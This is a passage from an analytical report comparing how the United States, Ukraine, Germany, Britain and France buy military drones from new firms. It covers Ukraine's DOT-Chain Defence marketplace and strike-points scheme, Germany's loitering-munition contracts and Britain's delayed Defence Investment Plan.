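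These are real deliveries during a war, and the forces there presumably needed protection from drones more than they needed attack drones. But uncrewed vehicles made up only about 6 percent of the items. The total covers the whole year, and the office did not exist until the end of June. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that Central Command had announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones in December 2025. The deliveries were probably due mostly to the war and to organisations that Hegseth later placed under the office. The totals don't show how much of the $782 million went to venture-backed firms.

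### Combat aircraft stayed with the Air Force

The Air Force took a different route with its uncrewed combat aircraft. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build and test the first designs. General Atomics is a long-established drone maker, but Anduril was then seven years old. Both companies had aircraft flying by the end of October 2025.

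One service ran this competition for an aircraft it had decided it wanted, and its five-year plan already included several billion dollars for it. Under those conditions, a venture-backed firm beat three of the largest prime contractors without a central drone office. That counts against the idea that services always protect their usual suppliers.

Anduril's example does not show that most start-ups could do the same, because Anduril had raised billions of dollars and bought the smaller company that designed its aircraft. The purchases will also take many years, so each competitor must be able to wait. The attack-drone rounds were open to much smaller companies, but the orders were worth tens of millions of dollars at most. Both programmes had funding before the firms competed.

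### A central office that promises to decentralise

On 30 September, Hegseth said the Pentagon would set up a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the use of drones across the forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wrote the same day that the drone office would "push decisions and dollars to the edge" of the operational forces (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*).

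West also leads Project Agincourt, the team that is planning the command. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that in October he and his deputy, Max Strasiser, published a roadmap that would give purchase decisions and money directly to front-line troops. They intend to measure success by how quickly troops with a problem at the front get a solution they can use in quantity.

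If West and Strasiser follow through, commanders would get back the role that Hegseth gave them in July 2025, this time with a central office to find the money. A central office can control the budget while units choose the product, and Ukraine's front-line units already buy drones in roughly this way. West and Strasiser have yet to show how much money a unit would control, or whether it could choose a drone that the central office had not approved.

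In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set a deadline of 31 December for discussing the command's buying powers with Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They want the first commander's name sent to the president by 7 January 2027 and the command working by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

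The command would open at about the time the attack-drone programme places its last orders. After that, officials expect the services to buy small drones from their regular budgets. The money would have to be in the fiscal 2028 request, which normally goes to Congress in February 2027. Companies deciding whether to keep their new production lines will want to see the amount.

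## Ukraine's purchases by front-line units

The Pentagon's drone office promises to give front-line troops money and a choice of products. Ukrainian brigades have had both since December 2024. By November 2026, Ukrainian units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items picked from an online catalogue. Ukraine is therefore the largest test so far of whether new firms get orders sooner when soldiers choose the products. But the state still approves the products, agrees their catalogue prices, pays the makers and buys most drones centrally.

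### How approval fell from years to weeks

Before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine bought weapons mostly from Ukroboronprom, a state conglomerate of Soviet-era factories. The General Staff, the armed forces' headquarters, wrote the requirements, and state design bureaus developed weapons to meet them, often over decades. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* cites a defence minister's statement that only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment were met between 2014 and 2020. Even a finished weapon needed one to two years of trials and paperwork before the forces formally adopted it.

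After the invasion, the government let new systems skip most of that last stage. A maker now needs only an "approval for operation", for which it submits five documents on the product's purpose, design and test results. For drones and jammers, a General Staff directorate runs the tests and issues the approval. Drones are often approved in two weeks, but other equipment can still take up to three months. The approval lasts only as long as the war, and officials expect to bring back the full procedure afterwards.

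Ukraine's main attack drone is the FPV ("first-person view"), which a pilot steers through its camera. The defence ministry at first couldn't buy FPVs through official channels because its equipment lists had no name for them. In 2023 the government therefore created a 30 billion hryvnia drone budget with simpler rules, and gave it to the state communications service instead of the ministry.

Kateryna Bondar's *What the United States Can Learn from Ukraine*, published by CSIS, says spending on drones and other commercial technology had reached about 165 billion hryvnias by 2025, nearly a third of all weapons spending. Her other CSIS report puts drones at 6.7 percent of the 2025 acquisition budget. The definitions presumably differ, and much of the budget is secret, so the true share is uncertain. Bondar has advised the Ukrainian government, and she relies heavily on interviews with officials,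 soldiers and manufacturers.

### Money for brigades, points for strikes

Ukraine's cabinet allowed nearly 700 military units to buy drones, jammers and similar equipment directly from makers, without waiting for an annual plan. Local governments could also give them money, and transferred 16 billion hryvnias in 2023.

In December 2024 the central government began sending units a monthly drone allowance. Ukrinform's *How decentralized procurement in AFU changing war game* puts it at 27 million hryvnias (about $650,000) for a brigade, 14 to 16 million for a regiment and 5 to 6 million for a battalion, citing Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the president's office. A basic FPV drone costs roughly 20,000 hryvnias, so a brigade could buy about 1,350 a month if it bought nothing else.

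Palisa credits the scheme with improving results. He points out that the armed forces made 40 percent more strikes in March 2025 than in November 2024, but concedes that many things affect military performance. The comparison has no control group, and the central agency was supplying drones throughout. A better test would compare brigades that got the money early with similar brigades that got it later, but that would be hard because Palisa says every combat unit takes part.

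Units can also earn buying power through success in battle. Brave1, a government body that supports defence start-ups, opened an online catalogue called the Brave1 Market in April 2025. Units in its points scheme upload videos of their strikes to Delta, the army's battlefield software, and Brave1 staff check them. At the end of the month the units receive points to spend on equipment, which a state fund pays for. By April 2026 units had bought goods worth more than 8.5 billion hryvnias this way, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Defence Procurement in Ukraine*.

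The General Staff can influence units' tactics and purchases by changing what earns points, without ordering any particular product. In early 2026, for example, it began awarding points for using ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

Points also favour units that are already doing well. About 400 units take part, and the top 50 make around 70 percent of recorded strikes, according to Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study that graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. If every strike earned the same number of points, an average unit in the top 50 would earn about 16 times as much as an average unit outside it. Some of the weaker units may make fewer strikes because they are short of drones.

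### One order, from account to delivery

Most of the growth since mid-2025 has been on a second platform, DOT-Chain Defence. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency, the central buying body, launched it in July 2025 with 12 brigades and a budget of 1 billion hryvnias. Ukrainska Pravda's *Less corruption, more competition* and CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* describe how it works.

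Suppose a Ukrainian brigade, like the American soldiers in the earlier example, needs a small attack drone that works under jamming. A company that makes one first gets the drone approved for operation. It then submits documents to the agency to show that it is a genuine business, has fulfilled earlier contracts and has no ties to Russia.

If the paperwork is in order, the two sides sign a framework contract that fixes the model, specification, price and maximum quantity, such as 10,000 drones over six months. The agency says this takes less than a week. Like an American IDIQ, the contract does not commit the state to buying the maximum.

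A product's price is the same for every military unit, so a brigade can compare products but can't negotiate prices. Drone makers generally have to give the state detailed cost calculations, which a forensic institute assesses, and their profit may not exceed 25 percent of production costs.

The General Staff and the ministry decide which units may use the platform and how much each may spend. Within that limit, someone in a company (perhaps a hundred soldiers) picks the drone. Brigade staff process the request and the commander approves it. The unit can pay from its ministry allowance or with strike points. The agency then signs a supplementary agreement with the maker for the exact quantity.

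The maker ships straight to the unit instead of through a central warehouse. The platform shows only the unit's region, and a delivery company arranges the address with the unit. One person in the unit places the order, another receives the goods and a third signs for them. The agency pays only after that signature. The unit can return faulty drones for replacement, and the maker pays a penalty for late delivery.

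State testers check a drone's quality before it is listed, the unit checks it on arrival, and other users post reviews. The reviews were the weakest check in spring 2026. Ukrainska Pravda looked at the platform from a customer's account and found few reviews, because only a brigade's buyers, not the soldiers who flew the drones, could post them.

### Who decides what

Ukraine now has three main ways of buying drones, and the state's role differs in each.

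| Function | Central purchase | DOT-Chain Defence | A unit's own budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the product | State | State | State |
| Choosing the model | General Staff, or a tender | Unit | Unit |
| Agreeing the price | Agency | Agency, one price for all units | Unit |
| Signing and paying | Agency | Agency | Unit |
| Delivery | Through central warehouses | Straight to the unit | Straight to the unit |

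The agency's director, Arsen Zhumadilov, describes the platform as centralised procurement with decentralised selection and delivery. Kryzhanivska quotes him as saying that orders paid for with strike points also go through his agency's contracts and invoices. The two marketplaces therefore depend more on the central buyer than they appear to.

This arrangement probably helps a small firm more than dealing separately with hundreds of buyers would. The firm signs one contract, gets one approval and can then sell to several hundred units. If one brigade doesn't like its drone, the firm can try another brigade, which an American start-up turned down by the Pentagon's drone office might not be able to do.

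### Deliveries so far

In autumn 2025 Zhumadilov said that nearly 200 brigades had received 130,000 drones, in 250 models from 80 companies, with delivery in ten days or less, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Official*. Later totals come from his agency or the defence ministry. Ukrainska Pravda gives the figures for spring 2026. InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026) gives the August figures, except for the value, which is in Центр журналистских расследований's *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) gives the latest totals. The number of units for that month, in Mukhina's *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026), is from a few weeks earlier.

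| Date | Items delivered since July 2025 | Value (hryvnias) | Units | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 130,000 | no figure | nearly 200 | 80 |
| Mid-April 2026 | no figure | 33 billion | 218 | 140 |
| Mid-August 2026 | over 1.2 million | 69 billion | 486 | 300 |
| 11 November 2026 | over 1.5 million | over 100 billion | over 500 | 300 |

At spring 2026 exchange rates, 100 billion hryvnias is about $2.3 billion, or roughly $1,500 an item. The Pentagon's attack-drone programme plans to buy 200,000 drones in all. The Ukrainian total also includes jammers, ground robots and munitions, so the comparison is loose, but Ukraine is clearly buying on a much larger scale.

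The "ten days or less" figure applies only to drones that the maker already has in stock. In November 2026 those took eight days on average, while orders for drones not yet built took about six weeks. Engineers on both sides change drone hardware every four to six weeks, Kryzhanivska reports, so some pre-ordered drones may be out of date when they arrive. Six weeks is still much faster than central purchasing, which CSIS says can take months.

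The platform also accounts for a smaller share of Ukrainian buying than its publicity suggests. It delivered 7 percent of FPV drones in 2025, and Zhumadilov said then that the share would reach 70 percent in 2026. By October and November, one in five of the drones the agency bought came through the platform. The agency seems to be well short of its target, although the later figure covers all drones, not only FPVs, and it isn't clear over what period.

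### What outsiders have found

Nobody outside the government appears to have audited the delivery totals, and the war gives officials good reason to keep the details secret. The independent evidence is mostly interviews. Ukrainska Pravda questioned about two dozen manufacturers and soldiers, who were mostly positive. One soldier said his unit chose the equipment, ordered it and received it within days. His account supports the claim about speed, but two dozen people are too few to show how typical such experiences were.

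The Columbia students report that during the battle for Pokrovsk, an elite Russian drone unit moved its radio links to frequencies that most Ukrainian jammers didn't cover. A Ukrainian drone operator told them that his unit posted an open request on Brave1 and had new jammers within a month. This is one person's account, but an annual requirements process could hardly work that fast.

Outside estimates differ on how much of the buying is decentralised. Kryzhanivska quotes a Ukrainian procurement expert who puts central purchasing at over 80 percent of the total. The Columbia students conclude that units at corps level and below obtain the vast majority of their systems independently. Both could be right if the expert was counting total spending, including on expensive missiles and shells, and the students were counting drones and other small items. Neither source gives the data behind its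 estimate.

The growth in the number of suppliers is better evidence that the reforms helped new firms. According to Columbia's study, the number of private defence companies rose from roughly 50 before 2022 to more than 900 in 2026. In a survey by Tech Force in UA, an industry association, 88 percent of defence-technology firms depended at least partly on direct purchases by units, and 64 percent had government contracts. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, since the war created enormous demand and volunteers were buying drones before the state did. But firms would have found it much harder to enter the market if each had needed a place on the General Staff's list.

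### Why officials kept control of the contracts

Central purchasing in Ukraine had a poor reputation. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some officials bought low-quality equipment at inflated prices, and that the General Staff's lists could favour friendly suppliers over those with effective drones. The marketplace lets auditors see when the ministry places a large order for a model that units don't choose for themselves.

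Letting front-line units choose what to buy doesn't remove the risk of corruption, because a commander with a budget can favour a friend's company. Many manufacturers told Kryzhanivska that this worried them. The agency tries to limit the damage by fixing prices for long periods. Tenders can be rigged as well. In December 2025 the State Audit Service summarised 116 reviews of defence purchases and listed discriminatory requirements, selective demands for bank guarantees and manipulated bids among the main problems.

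CSIS's main doubt is whether a bottom-up system can standardise and produce in quantity. Units bought familiar products from companies they knew. The public catalogue alone offered more than 550 types of unmanned system, many of which didn't connect to Delta. The ministry couldn't see what units were buying, so it couldn't place the large orders that would let the best makers expand.

Kryzhanivska describes the result as a "zoo of technologies". Soldiers have to learn many systems, and makers adjust their drones for individual brigades instead of mass-producing one model. She says Russia invents less but has been better at picking a few effective designs, such as its Geran long-range drones, and building them in large numbers. The variety of Ukraine's drones also has a military advantage, because the Russians have to prepare for many different ones.

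CSIS expected the platform to solve much of this by combining units' orders into bigger contracts. It based that forecast on interviews with the people running the system, when the pilot covered 12 brigades. Results since then have been mixed. The number of listed products rose from 536 in spring 2026 to over 1,800 in November, which doesn't look like standardisation. But a listed product may have few buyers, and the agency hasn't published how orders are divided among models.

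Ukrainska Pravda found that units choosing for themselves still tended to prefer well-known makers, even when other firms' products were as good. In February 2026 the agency ran a promotion called "Cupidrones" to match units with lesser-known suppliers. A brigade commander, like a procurement official, has reasons to stay with a drone that has worked before, but the commander finds out sooner, within days, if it stops working.

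### One agency and more tenders

On 1 January 2026 the government merged the Defence Procurement Agency, which bought weapons, with the State Logistics Operator, which bought food, clothing and other supplies. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* that the ministry wanted one body to handle both kinds of contract and hoped to use staff and money better. It had planned to delay the merger until martial law ended.

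The ministry's Public Anti-Corruption Council objected to the merger, arguing that the two agencies worked in different markets and that combining them could make purchases less transparent. The Anti-Corruption Action Center, a campaign group, pointed out that NATO advises against reorganising procurement on this scale during a war. Neither objection concerned who chooses the drones. The number of units on the marketplace more than doubled in the ten months after the merger, so Ukraine centralised the signing of contracts while letting more units choose their drones.

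The ministry has since moved towards central competition for some drones. In spring 2026 it began calculating its central drone orders from units' choices on the marketplaces and each model's performance in the strike-points system. In principle this answers CSIS's question about scale, because units try many models and the state then buys the best ones in bulk.

In June the agency announced its first competitive tender for tens of thousands of heavy bomber and medium-range strike drones, and planned to split the order among several makers, according to Delo.ua's *Україна вперше проведе конкурентний тендер на десятки тисяч ударних дронів*. LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026) reports that by October the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price.

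A tender for drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, soon led to a dispute. The drone maker General Cherry said the agency may have written the specifications to suit one product, and called the procedure illegal. Serhii Sternenko, a prominent volunteer who raises money for drones, accused the company of trying to wreck the tender. The case went to court and to appeal, and the ministry went ahead with the purchase, according to LB.ua's *Скандал навколо тендера на оптоволоконні дрони* (2026).

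The accusation may be unfounded, but it shows a drawback of returning to central specifications. On the marketplace, a maker that thinks a rival has an unfair advantage can still sell to any unit that wants its drone, whereas in a tender for the whole army, the specification determines who can compete. A competition based on price can also reject a drone that costs 20 percent more but hits twice as often, unless the specification accounts for the higher hit rate.

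### Whether makers can live on these orders

The marketplace gets a firm its first order quickly, but the firm must fund production itself because the agency pays after delivery. On central drone contracts, the state can pay up to 70 percent in advance. A firm may therefore wait longer for a central order but need less capital to fill it.

A drone maker can need millions of dollars to cover its costs until it is paid. Suppose it sells 5,000 FPV drones a month at 20,000 hryvnias each and earns the maximum permitted profit, so its costs are 80 million hryvnias a month. If it is paid two months after buying the parts, it needs roughly 160 million hryvnias, about $3.6 million, to cover those two months. Most Ukrainian start-ups can't raise that much. Columbia's study puts typical early investments at $200,000 to $1.5 million, with a few rounds of $2.5 million to $5 million in 2025. Zhumadilov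 told Ukrainska Pravda that the agency was preparing advance payments linked to demand and delivery speed.

The platform gives makers of more complex drones up to 60 days to dispatch an order. One manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that its production took much longer, so it has to build expensive drones before anyone orders them. The agency also tends not to renew a framework contract until it has expired, so a firm may have to stop taking orders in the contract's last weeks. Changing a price or adding a new model requires more paperwork.

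The average maker's orders are not large by venture standards. If the 300 makers had shared the 100 billion hryvnias equally, each would have received about $7.6 million over 16 months, or $5.7 million a year, of which at most $1.1 million would be profit. Sales are probably very uneven, so a few firms may be doing well and many may be selling very little.

Ukrainian defence start-ups tracked by Brave1 raised about $5 million from private investors in 2023, more than $40 million in 2024 and more than $105 million in 2025. By comparison, the American firm Anduril raised $5 billion in a single round in May 2026. The 2025 investment in Ukraine went to just over fifty companies, perhaps one in eighteen of the country's private defence firms. Most Ukrainian makers therefore grew on their founders' money, sales and small grants, not on venture capital. Their success is good evidence that units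 will buy from new firms, but weaker evidence that unit-level orders can support companies built like American start-ups.

Export rules also discouraged investors. Ukraine banned arms exports for most of the war and issued its first permits for controlled military goods only in February 2026. Until then, a company could expect to sell almost entirely to wartime Ukraine, with capped profits. Many firms set up branches abroad to reach foreign investors and customers, and some now take part in the Pentagon's drone competitions.

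The larger limit was the state's budget. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, estimated that the industry could have produced $35 billion worth of equipment in 2025, while the state expected to buy $12 billion to $12.5 billion. Arms makers have an interest in high estimates of their capacity, and Fedirko was arguing for exports. But even if he overstated it by half, some of that capacity would still have gone unused. Letting units choose changed which firms got the money and how fast, but it couldn't generate enough orders to use the remaining capacity.

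Investors and soldiers also want different things from a contract. Columbia's study concludes that makers need stable orders over several years before they can invest in larger factories. Kryzhanivska thinks such contracts suit Ukraine badly because a drone can be obsolete within months. A possible compromise is for the state to guarantee a monthly budget without committing to any particular model, which is roughly what the brigade allowances do. This makes income predictable for the industry as a whole but not for any single firm.

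### What would carry over to peacetime

Ukraine buys drones quickly partly because it is at war. The short approval procedure is a wartime exemption, and units accept a drone that is good enough for the mission and will probably be destroyed on it. In peacetime a ministry expects equipment to last, and its officials have more reason to fear a failure. Foreign aid also provides part of Ukraine's generous drone funding. A country that pays for everything itself would have to weigh drones against hospitals and pensions, and would find it harder to let several hundred units spend freely.

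Ukraine's factories, engineers and front line are also all in one country, so a maker can deliver within days and send someone to fix a problem. An American brigade in the Pacific would wait longer, no matter how quickly the Pentagon signed the contract. Ukrainian makers can also use cheap Chinese parts, because DOT-Chain can't require Ukrainian-made components. American law forbids Chinese parts in the Pentagon's attack-drone programme, where a shortage of permitted parts has probably delayed deliveries.

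A peacetime army would find combat feedback the hardest part of Ukraine's system to reproduce. Ukraine recorded about 820,000 drone strikes on video in 2025, and both the points system and the ministry's ranking of drones depend on such footage. Such an army could score drones in exercises against its own jammers, as the Pentagon does in its competitions, but its units would get a few days of evidence a year instead of thousands of results a day.

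Ukrainian soldiers also order equipment and leave feedback from their own phones, which Columbia's students think American secrecy rules wouldn't allow.

Other parts of Ukraine's system don't depend on the war. In peacetime, a ministry could approve a list of products, agree one price for each, let units choose from it and pay the makers centrally. In Wavell Room's *Ukraine's Brigade level Commercial Approach*, the British Army fellow Laurence Thomson recommends something similar for Britain, with brigades buying below a cost threshold while higher headquarters handle training and standards. He would not copy the whole system, which developed partly because Ukraine lacked working headquarters between its brigades and its central command. He also warns that when brigades compete for scarce drones, some may not get enough.

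An approved list is useful only if new firms can get on it and units have money to spend. The US Army opened an online drone marketplace in March 2026, but the roughly 30 systems first listed all came from programmes the Army's drone office already managed. American operational units also don't usually have budgets for buying weapons. In July 2026, Canada opened a marketplace modelled on Ukraine's and had awarded 12 contracts through it by late November, according to Kryzhanivska's *Drone Marketplace* (2026).

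## National reforms in Europe, Israel and Canada

Canada's marketplace is one of several recent attempts to bring new drone makers into buying systems more conventional than Ukraine's. Germany, Britain, France and Israel have also changed their buying rules or offices, but central bodies remain in charge of most contracts in all five countries. The evidence on these reforms is thinner than for the United States or Ukraine because much of it comes from government announcements, trade news and the firms themselves.

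### Germany's central office and its parliament

The BAAINBw, Germany's central buying body, has about 13,000 staff and negotiates contracts for all the armed forces. But the defence ministry must submit any contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and the contract has no legal effect until the committee approves it. The rule, which the Bundestag's researchers quote in full, covers development and operating contracts as well as purchases.

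Most of the delay in German procurement probably occurs before contracts reach the committee, while officials and companies are still preparing them. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record kept by a defence-news site, counts 103 submissions worth more than €83.5 billion in 2025. By the summer recess of 2026 the committee had cleared 44 more, and the ministry planned to submit roughly 100 others before the end of the year. By 4 November the committee had decided only about 24 of those. It approved all twelve that it considered on 23 September and six of the seven planned for 4 November, and the seventh was taken off the agenda without explanation. In September the chairman of the defence committee, Thomas Röwekamp, proposed abolishing the €25 million rule, but these figures suggest that might not save much time.

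The government has also changed the earlier steps. In October 2025 it sent parliament a bill on faster planning and buying, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2025), and the law followed in February 2026. Officials may now pay suppliers in advance and favour European bidders, and they can more easily buy products that companies already sell.

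Advance payments probably matter most to a start-up. An advance of 8 percent on a $100 million order would pay for the illustrative $8 million factory, so the firm could wait for the order before building and would not need investors to fund it. But the law permits advances without requiring them. German officials already make large advances to established suppliers. For example, they prepaid about €560 million of a €650 million order for two Patriot air-defence units to get an earlier place in the queue. It isn't clear how often young firms have received advances.

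Start-ups took part in the debate over the bill. The drone maker Stark gave the committee on economic affairs a written opinion (Horstmann, 2025, *Stellungnahme STARK zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*) less than four months before the budget committee approved Stark's first large German contract.

In May 2026 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, presented a reorganisation of the BAAINBw, the military procurement agency. The agency will sort purchases by domain, such as land or space, and by type. Urgent or off-the-shelf purchases will go through a fast track, new technology through an innovation track and major programmes through a third track. Work began in the summer, but the ministry has published no milestones. The agency will also have much more to do, because the ministry expects annual defence spending to rise from about €118 billion in 2026 to €188 billion in 2030.

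An innovation centre for the German armed forces opened in February 2026. It brings soldiers, planners, researchers and procurement staff together with companies, including start-ups. It has no purchasing budget, and the German procurement office, the BAAINBw, still places the orders. Working prototypes may therefore stall for lack of money, as they have at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, unless the BAAINBw's innovation track has funds set aside for them.

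### Two start-ups and Rheinmetall

Germany ordered drones from Quantum Systems, Helsing and Stark in 2025, but the clearest test of its procurement system is a purchase of loitering munitions for the German brigade in Lithuania. On 25 February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved a combined €536 million for Helsing and Stark, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). In April the committee approved a third contract, with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker.

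The figures for the two start-ups come mainly from Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* and DroneXL (2026), a drone-news site. The Rheinmetall figures come from Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026).

| Firm and drone | First approval | Reported number | Implied cost per drone | Ceiling first planned | Parliament's cap |
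|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing HX-2 | about €268 million | 4,300 | €62,000 | €1.46 billion | €1 billion |
| Stark Virtus | about €268 million | 2,200 | €122,000 | €2.86 billion | €1 billion |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 | almost €300 million | about 2,500 | just under €120,000 | almost €2.4 billion | €1 billion |

The implied costs probably include testing, training and ground equipment, so the drones themselves should be cheaper. Even so, the €25 million threshold is low. The ministry could buy only about 400 HX-2s at €62,000 each before it needed parliament's approval.

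The committee cut the combined ceiling for the two start-ups from about €4.3 billion to €2 billion. Its members feared "billions in de facto budget commitments" over many years. Reports differ on what the cap means. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) describes options worth up to €1 billion on top of each first order, while Großwald describes a limit of €1 billion per manufacturer, with new approval needed before each further release of money. Either way, the state does not have to order the optional drones, as osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones* notes, although the sum in its headline is wrong.

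In September Stark still described the contract as a €2.9 billion framework, according to Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026). Stark may have been quoting the maximum the ministry first planned. An investor who treated the €2.9 billion as a sales forecast would expect almost three times what parliament has allowed.

The two start-ups had very different trial results. In October 2025 all 17 of Helsing's test flights for the German military succeeded, while Stark's drone missed its target in all four attempts before British and German forces, DroneXL reports. When it signed the contract, Stark said joint testing had shown the drone's accuracy (STARK (2026)). Ukraine reportedly held off on ordering more of Helsing's HX-2 drones after setbacks at the front, and according to a separate briefing from Kyiv, Russian jamming had cut the drone's hit rate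 to 36 percent. Helsing denied both claims.

Rheinmetall didn't have a working demonstrator when the Bundeswehr tested the others, so it missed the first round. A central buyer therefore chose two young firms ahead of the country's largest arms maker, the opposite of what critics of central buying would predict. But Rheinmetall received a slightly larger first order seven weeks later. Andreas Schwarz, who speaks for the Social Democrats on defence budgets, told Defense News that lawmakers wanted to "treat everybody equally". The ministry also wanted three suppliers in case one never reached series production. Buying from all three keeps more firms in the market but gives a company little reward for doing well in the trials.

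Rheinmetall opened a production line for its drone in Neuss in May, about a month after the approval. This fits the theory that a prime can prepare for production sooner than a start-up. Helsing also had a head start, because by February 2025 it had an order for 6,000 attack drones for Ukraine.

A venture-backed firm's shareholders can also become a political problem. Green members of parliament objected that the American investor Peter Thiel owned part of Stark. The ministry told lawmakers that he held a passive minority stake, and Stark said the stake was below 10 percent and carried no special voting rights. The contract went ahead despite the objection, which a state-owned or family-owned supplier would not have faced.

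By late November the two start-ups had firm orders only for qualification, the formal proof that a drone meets the military's standards, and not for series production, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The 6,500 drones in the table are therefore a plan that parliament has agreed in principle to fund, and the government can cancel if a drone fails. Stark's drone passed its tests with live warheads in late August and Helsing's in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The buying agency expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). Rheinmetall is due to start delivering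 in the first half of 2027, according to Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned*.

If the first deliveries are on time, they will come about 14 months after the October 2025 trials. The illustrative start-up with 20 months of cash could survive that wait if it had raised the money shortly before the trials, but its investors would still not know how many drones Germany would buy.

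Later orders suggest that the attack drone purchase was not a one-off. On 14 October the budget committee approved a seven-year framework for drones that catch other drones in nets, and the BAAINBw signed it the next day. According to trade reports, the contractor is ARGUS Interception and the framework has a ceiling of more than €1.1 billion for about 450 systems, with a first order of about €165 million. A week later the agency ordered six counter-drone vehicles from the Munich firm TYTAN Technologies, but did not publish the price.

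### Britain's late money

Britain has reorganised more than Germany but has announced smaller awards to new firms. In March 2025 the Ministry of Defence put its procurement, digital, science and infrastructure teams under one group, led since that October by a National Armaments Director. A new body, UK Defence Innovation, combines the ministry's innovation and grant schemes under a single £400 million budget. An online "Dynamic Market" lets ministry teams run smaller competitions, which tend to close within a month.

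*Selling to the UK MoD is full of friction for defence startups* (Sawers, 2026) describes most of these changes. The article is about a guide for founders by the investment firm Keen Venture Partners. Keen wants its companies to win British contracts, but misleading founders about how to win them would do little to help it. The guide warns that few of the ministry's innovation grants bring a company close to a funded contract, because different officials control the grant money and the procurement money. Robbie Hicks, a former army officer who helped write the guide, welcomes the reforms but says their effect on procurement has yet to appear.

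Official statistics partly explain the frustration. In 2024/25 small and medium-sized firms received £1.2 billion, or about 4 percent, of the £31.7 billion that the ministry spent directly with British industry. They also received money as subcontractors to primes such as BAE Systems. These figures cover every kind of small supplier and end before most of the reforms began, so they are most useful as a baseline.

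The ministry does have a faster route through its accelerated contracting team, Commercial X. In May 2026 the team gave 13 British companies contracts worth up to £4 million each, or up to £52 million in total. At the implied German price for an HX-2, £4 million would buy about 75 drones. An order that size would be useful to a company with ten employees, but it wouldn't justify building a factory.

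In June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a Rapid AI Delivery taskforce to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026) reports that founders and investors doubted it could overcome the ministry's usual delays. Craig Beddis, who runs the simulation company Hadean, said the ministry "can't match up users with real need and funding", and that firms could not go on providing free trials. Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group called the taskforce credible but thought the system beneath it was not designed for such speed. Both Beddis and Bloxham would gain from faster contracts. Hadean has also sold to the Pentagon, so Beddis can compare the two customers, though a firm with American orders is likely to think well of the American system.

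The history of the Defence Investment Plan, which was to set out what the ministry would buy, gives some support to their complaint about funding. The government promised the plan for autumn 2025 but did not publish it until 30 June 2026, because the ministry and the Treasury disagreed about how to pay for it, according to Xinhua's *Britain to invest additional 20 bln USD in defence* (2026). John Healey resigned as defence secretary that month, saying the funding fell "well short" of what was needed. The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) announced the extra money, which brings planned defence spending to nearly £300 billion over four years.

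Drones and autonomous systems are to get about £5 billion over those four years, according to *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* (Singsit, 2026). That is less than 2 percent of the total. If small firms received 4 percent of the £5 billion directly, as they do of the ministry's other spending with industry, they would share about £50 million a year, roughly the maximum value of the Commercial X contracts. Their share could be much higher, because start-ups are more active in drones than in submarines and the plan doesn't settle who will get the money.

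The delay lasted about nine months, almost half the time a start-up with 20 months of cash can survive. It came from a dispute over the size of the budget, which faster contracting couldn't have resolved. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Keir Starmer unveils £15B UK defense investment plan ahead of NATO summit* that critics called the plan too little and too late, and that Starmer accepted that new governments could build on it. By late July Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and Healey had become chancellor, with control of the Treasury. Healey may therefore be able to reduce the shortfall he resigned over, but companies have to wait for another set of decisions.

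### France's rising share

France's central buying body, the DGA, appears from its own figures to have clearly succeeded in getting more money to smaller companies. The defence ministry adopted a policy in 2018 to open procurement to them, and created an agency that offers them grants, project money and chances to test prototypes in Ukraine. The DGA also simplified its procedures. It reports that the share of defence spending that reached small and mid-sized firms rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2024.

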